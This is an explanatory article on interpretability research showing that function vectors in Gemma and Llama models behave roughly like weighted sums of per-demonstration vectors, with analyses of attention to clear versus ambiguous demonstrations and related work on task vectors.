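The researchers tested six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using prompts with 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations. Five tasks were ordinary, such as naming capitals, and five mixed clear demonstrations with ambiguous ones. Each prompt had its own function vector, the sum of the outputs of 20 to 70 function-vector heads at the last position. To measure a vector's quality, the researchers added it at various layers and strengths to prompts without demonstrations and recorded the best accuracy.

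### A vector for each demonstration

To get the vector for demonstration $i$, the researchers ran the model on the full prompt but let the last position attend only to that demonstration and the test input. They then looked for weights that rebuild the full function vector from these separate vectors:

$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^n w_i v_i$$

A least-squares fit chooses one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts, so $w_2$ is the weight of whichever demonstration comes second.

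In Gemma-2 2B, with three or five demonstrations, the mean cosine similarity between the real and rebuilt vectors was at least 0.925, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The mean $R^2$, the share of the variation in the real vector that the rebuilt one accounts for, was at least 0.875. When added to prompts without demonstrations, the rebuilt vectors were at least 97 per cent as accurate as the real ones, according to the conference slides for *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. The fit was worse for longer prompts. In a small test with 20 demonstrations, $R^2$ ranged from 0.69 to 0.90, and the rebuilt vectors' accuracy was between 82 and 112 per cent of that of the real ones.

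A sum may seem inevitable, since the output of an attention head is a weighted sum by definition. For one head with fixed matching scores, it almost is. Let $e_i$ be the total of the exponentiated scores for the tokens of demonstration $i$, and $u_i$ the average content that the head reads there. Let $e_0$ and $u_0$ be the same quantities for the test input, and $Z$ the sum of all the $e$'s. The head's full output $a$, and its output $v_i$ when it sees only demonstration $i$, are

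$$a = \frac{e_0 u_0 + \sum_i e_i u_i}{Z}, \qquad v_i = \frac{e_0 u_0 + e_i u_i}{e_0 + e_i}$$

Combining the two gives

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{e_i + e_0}{Z}\, v_i \;-\; \frac{(n-1)\,e_0}{Z}\, u_0$$

The full output is therefore a weighted sum of the separate ones, minus a correction for counting the test input $n$ times.

This could fail in a real model for two reasons. Hiding a demonstration from the last position in early layers changes that position's query in later layers, and therefore the matching scores. The fitted weights are also the same for every prompt, even though the scores vary. The close fit means neither problem is severe. We learn something about the model from this, but less than we would if the heads could have combined the demonstrations in any way.

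### Does the shared test input inflate the fit?

The formula also shows a weakness in the evidence. Every $v_i$ and the full vector include the test input's content, $u_0$, so they would match to some extent even if the demonstrations contributed nothing. They may also match because they all come from prompts for the same task.

The researchers ran two control tests. In one, they shuffled the separate vectors among prompts, then tried to rebuild one prompt's function vector by summing another prompt's vectors. The cosine similarity was often still 0.80 to 0.85, and $R^2$ was often 0.70 to 0.80. In the other, they scrambled the entries of the separate vectors and randomly flipped some of their signs, and the match fell to almost nothing.

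Most of the original match therefore comes from what all prompts for a task share. The match is closer with the right prompt's vectors, but the shuffle changed both the demonstrations and the test input, so either could explain the improvement. A better control would keep the test input and take only the demonstrations from another prompt.

The results are good evidence that demonstrations contribute task information that adds up, but weaker evidence that the sum preserves what is specific to each demonstration. Adding the rebuilt vector to a new prompt can't settle whether it does, because Todd and colleagues' averages over many prompts also make the model perform the task.

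### What the weights depend on

To find out what sets the weights, the researchers compared the normal model with a version without contextualization, the exchange of information between demonstrations that Bakalova and colleagues had discovered. In this version, the demonstrations and the test input cannot attend to one another, but the last position can still attend to all of them.

On ordinary tasks, the blocked version favours later demonstrations. In Gemma-2 2B, the function-vector heads gave five country-capital pairs 12, 14, 14, 17 and 22 per cent of their attention, in that order. In longer prompts, contextualization evens this out. On the capital task with ten demonstrations, it moved the average position of the heads' attention from 5.98 to 5.44, close to the 5.5 that equal attention would give. With three demonstrations, contextualization moved attention slightly later on most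 tasks.

On ambiguous prompts, attention depends on content as well as position. About two thirds of the demonstrations in these prompts also fitted a rival rule, as "let → let" fits both the past tense and copying. The table shows the percentage of attention that each of ten past-tense demonstrations received, with the three clear ones in bold:

| Position | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 | 5 | **6** | 7 | 8 | **9** | 10 |
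|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked version | 6 | 6 | **9** | 7 | 7 | **10** | 8 | 9 | **13** | 11 |
| Normal model | 4 | 5 | **27** | 5 | 5 | **18** | 4 | 5 | **16** | 6 |

The three clear demonstrations together received 32 per cent of the attention in the blocked version and 61 per cent in the normal model. A clear demonstration received about 1.4 times as much attention as an ambiguous one in the blocked version, and more than four times as much in the normal model.

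The fitted weights changed in a similar way. With five past-tense demonstrations, of which the second and fourth were clear, the weights of those two rose from 0.21 to 0.39 and from 0.32 to 0.50. The first rose from 0.10 to 0.21, the third fell from 0.16 to 0.07, and the fifth fell from 0.35 to −0.01. But a fitted weight does not simply measure attention. On the capital task, contextualized attention was spread almost evenly over five demonstrations, yet the second had a weight of 0.36 and the others had weights between 0.17 and 0.23.

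In the normal model, the effect of deleting demonstration $i$ also differs from $w_i v_i$, because $v_i$ already includes information that the demonstration took in from earlier ones. Deleting "let → let" from the start of a prompt would remove its term from the sum, but it could also change the keys at "made" later in the prompt, and therefore how much attention "make → made" receives.

### Swapping the keys

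Even in the blocked version, the clear demonstrations received somewhat more attention, and this preference came from the keys. Replacing the ambiguous demonstrations' keys with keys from clear demonstrations in other prompts for the same task, while keeping the last position's query fixed, removed the preference, and attention again depended mainly on position. The replacements had the same number of tokens, so nothing in the prompt changed position. Giving the clear demonstrations ambiguous keys had a similar effect. In the blocked version, a demonstration's key can't contain information about the other demonstrations, so the key of "make → made" must attract more attention by itself.

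The researchers conclude that the heads favour demonstrations that identify the task, but the heads could instead favour any pair whose output differs from its input. In four of the five ambiguous tasks, the ambiguous demonstrations are the ones whose output repeats the input, such as "menu → menu" in a French translation task, so either preference would produce the same pattern.

The fifth task helps to separate these explanations. It asks for Japanese translations, and its ambiguous pairs are English words whose Japanese translation is also correct Chinese, so the output still differs from the input. The clear demonstrations still had the largest fitted weights in five-demonstration prompts, but contextualization concentrated attention much less. With ten demonstrations, the evenness of attention (1 means equal attention to all demonstrations) fell from 0.99 to 0.98 for Japanese, compared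 with 0.98 to 0.88 for the past tense. A preference for informative demonstrations therefore seems likely, but part of the effect on the other tasks may come from a preference for pairs whose output differs from the input. Prompts in which copying is the correct rule would be a useful test, because "make → make" would then be the informative demonstration.

### Does contextualization change attention or content?

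Bakalova and colleagues found that ambiguous demonstrations usefully change the vectors at later, clear ones. Their experiment replaced keys and values together, so they couldn't tell how the change helps. It could alter the keys, so that the last position attends more to the clear demonstrations, or it could alter the values, which changes the content that the last position reads from them.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* separates the two by switching contextualization on or off independently for the queries and keys (QK) and for the values (V). Let $F(QK, V)$ be the quality of the resulting function vector, with 1 for activations from the normal model and 0 for those from the blocked version. The total gain from contextualization is $F(1,1) - F(0,0)$. The researchers divide it with Shapley values, which average the gain from each switch over the two possible orders:

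$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

$$\phi_{V} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(0,1) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(1,0)\big]$$

Suppose the four accuracies were as follows:

| | Values from blocked version | Values from normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys from blocked version | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Queries and keys from normal model | 0.50 | 0.60 |

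Switching the queries and keys to those of the normal model gains 0.20 if the values still come from the blocked version and 0.24 if they come from the normal model, so the average is $\phi_{QK} = 0.22$. Switching the values gains 0.06 if the queries and keys still come from the blocked version and 0.10 if they come from the normal model, so $\phi_V = 0.08$. The two averages add up to the total gain of 0.30, even though each switch helps slightly more when the other has also been made.

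The researchers repeated this for every combination of model, task, number of demonstrations and, on ambiguous tasks, two arrangements of the clear demonstrations. The table counts the combinations in which each Shapley value was at least 0.05:

| What contributed | Ordinary tasks | Ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys only | 25 | 93 |
| Values only | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 12 | 53 |
| Neither | 48 | 31 |
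| Total | 90 | 180 |

On ambiguous tasks, queries and keys contributed to the improvement in 146 of 180 combinations, and values contributed in 56. Contextualization therefore improves the function vector mainly by changing which demonstrations the last position attends to. On ordinary tasks, contextualization made no clear improvement in more than half of the combinations.

The role of the values varied widely among models. On ambiguous tasks, they contributed in 22 of 30 combinations for Gemma-2 9B, but in only three for Gemma-2 27B and one for the 8B Llama model. Contextualized values sometimes made the function vector worse, and the researchers don't know why.

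### What the test input contributes

Attention depends on the query at the last position as well as on the keys. That query can draw on both the test input and the demonstrations, so the researchers replaced it with the query from a corrupted prompt and left the keys and values intact. The corrupted prompt had either a different test input or demonstrations from an unrelated task.

On most ambiguous tasks, the two kinds of corruption had different effects. Changing the test input mainly reduced the total attention to the demonstrations. Changing the demonstrations mainly moved attention from the clear ones to the ambiguous ones, and it lowered the quality of the function vector more. The slides include results for one ambiguous task:

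| Source of the query | Accuracy of the function vector | Total attention to demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 52% | 94% |
| Different test input | 39% | 77% |
| Demonstrations from another task | 19% | 82% |

Replacing all the demonstrations changes many more tokens than replacing the test input, and that alone could explain a larger effect. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that in the capitalization task, replacing the test input disturbed the preference for clear demonstrations and lowered accuracy more than replacing the demonstrations did.

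Input similarity may explain that exception. In the capitalization task, an ambiguous pair such as "Jupiter → Jupiter" has a capitalized input, while a clear pair such as "indigo → Indigo" has a lower-case one. If the test input is also in lower case, a head that selects demonstrations with similar inputs would select the same ones as a head that selects informative pairs.

Ordinary tasks showed no consistent pattern. The capital task depended more on the test input, while the past-tense task depended more on the demonstrations. In some settings, corrupting either the test input or the demonstrations had little effect.

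In a preliminary experiment on Gemma-2 2B, queries from prompts that demonstrated the wrong rule, by pairing each input with itself or reversing inputs and outputs, often worked nearly as well as the original query. The query may therefore indicate only the general kind of task. This would fit the key-swap results, in which the keys carried much of the information about which demonstrations were clear.

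### Informative or similar?

Kernel regression also computes a weighted sum, but it weights each example by its similarity to the test input. In a prompt with the demonstrations "let → let" and "make → made" and the test input "get", a kernel based on spelling would give more weight to "let → let". The function-vector heads would probably give more weight to "make → made", because it rules out copying.

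A vote between "let" and "made" also couldn't produce the right answer, "got". If the heads instead add up descriptions of the task, later layers can apply the past tense to "get".

Softmax attention is still formally equivalent to kernel regression, but these results count against the assumption, made in much of the theory of in-context learning, that the kernel measures how similar two inputs are. They are consistent with the results of Bakalova and colleagues, who exchanged keys and queries between valid prompts. These findings, like theirs, may not extend to classification with arbitrary labels, where Gao and Gao found heads that match sentences by class.

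### Why a model might learn such weights

The researchers also analysed an idealised transformer to show that training could favour this arrangement. It has to choose between two tasks, A and B, each of which assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to every item in a finite set. A demonstration is ambiguous if both tasks give its input the same output. The model is a single attention head between two MLPs:

$$\phi\Big(x_{n+1},\; \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\, \psi(x_i, y_i)\Big)$$

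Here $\psi$ turns each demonstration into a vector, the attention weights $a_i$ average these vectors, and $\phi$ uses the average to predict the output for the test input $x_{n+1}$. Training minimises the squared error plus penalties on the length of the longest demonstration vector and on how steeply $\phi$ can change.

Theorem M.1 describes every optimal solution that does better than chance. All clear demonstrations of a task produce the same vector, whatever their words. When a prompt contains both kinds of demonstration, the ambiguous ones receive less attention. The proof goes roughly as follows:

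1. The penalties make long vectors and steep functions costly. The cheapest way to tell the tasks apart is to give them opposite vectors, $u$ for A and $-u$ for B, and let the answer change linearly between the two.
2. A single ambiguous demonstration is no evidence for either task. If the tasks disagree about the test input, the best answer is 0, halfway between $+1$ and $-1$. The demonstration's vector therefore can't be $u$ or $-u$.
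3. One clear demonstration of task A is enough to identify it, so the average must equal $u$ however many ambiguous demonstrations the prompt also contains. If an ambiguous demonstration with a vector of 0 had a weight of 0.3, the average would be only $0.7u$. The ambiguous demonstrations must therefore have a weight of exactly zero.

Real attention heads are less selective. In the past-tense prompts above, the seven ambiguous demonstrations still received 34 per cent of the attention. The idealised model also has no contextualization, because each matching score depends only on one demonstration and the test input. The theorem can explain why clear demonstrations attract attention in the blocked version, but not why they attract so much more when the demonstrations can attend to one another. The researchers present it as a starting point for further theory.

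### What one summed vector leaves out

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) independently proposed that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. They used Hendel and colleagues' method, which takes the whole running vector at the last arrow. Their theory for simplified transformers predicts that later demonstrations have larger weights, and they found the same trend in a language model when they altered one demonstration at a time.

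Their theory also predicts that if an inserted task vector acts like one demonstration with input $x$ and output $y$, a linear attention layer can learn only the matrix $W = y x^\top$ from it, up to a constant. This matrix turns every input into a multiple of $y$, so it can map $x$ to $y$ but can't also map $y$ back to $x$ unless the two vectors are equal or opposite.

Dong and colleagues tested this with prompts that mix a rule with its reverse, such as "a → A" and "B → b". With ten demonstrations, Llama-7B switched the case of letters correctly every time. With only the task vector, it was right 55 per cent of the time, usually producing the right letter but often in the wrong case. Its accuracy was 91 and 99 per cent with task vectors for each direction alone. The full prompt also did much better than the task vector on most other two-way tasks, so a prompt can convey information that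 a single task vector does not hold.

The terms in the sum may also depend on one another. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct prompts with examples of adding a hidden number, such as "5 → 12" and "20 → 27". Three attention heads carried most of the information about the number. Replacing their outputs with averages lowered accuracy from 87 to 43 per cent. Each example contributed a signal for the difference between its own output and input, even when the differences varied across examples.

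When all the demonstrations added the same number, the strengths of their signals were mostly negatively correlated. Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which later demonstrations compensate for errors in earlier signals. If two signals have errors with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, their average has variance $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. Averaging therefore halves the variance if the errors are independent, and reduces it to a quarter if their correlation is −0.5. Independent contributions would not normally produce the negative correlations, but the correlations don't show that one signal causes another to change.

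A function vector is also a sum over heads, so the supporting and suppressing heads that Wang identified can offset each other. A demonstration could therefore strongly affect several heads but barely change their sum. Some heads that suppressed the right answer on one task supported it on another.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* covers only tasks that map one word or short phrase to another and only contributions that pass through the selected heads. It therefore leaves out any help the demonstrations give the model in interpreting the test input.

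### From added vectors to probabilities

The demonstrations' effects on the answer may not add up, even if their contributions inside the model add up exactly, because later layers still have to apply the task to the test input and the final softmax is nonlinear. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes demonstrations as evidence that accumulates in the log-odds, $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$. The probability itself follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

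Suppose that the log-odds of the right answer start at −4 and every demonstration adds 2:

| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | – |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

All four demonstrations contribute equally to the log-odds, but removing any one of them from the full prompt lowers the probability by only 0.10. The four leave-one-out effects sum to 0.40, less than half of the total gain in probability, 0.96. With two demonstrations in the prompt, removing one would lower the probability by 0.38, even though it contributes the same amount to the log-odds.

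When a prompt mixes several tasks, the output probabilities also may not match the proportions of the demonstrations. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models 20 demonstrations each of naming a country's capital, naming its continent and capitalizing its name, in random order. If each demonstration had the same effect on the output, each of the three answers would have a probability of about one third, but GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital. Yet Xiong and colleagues could reproduce this kind of mixed output by inserting weighted averages of the separate tasks' vectors. The vectors can therefore combine by averaging even when the output probabilities don't match the mix of demonstrations.
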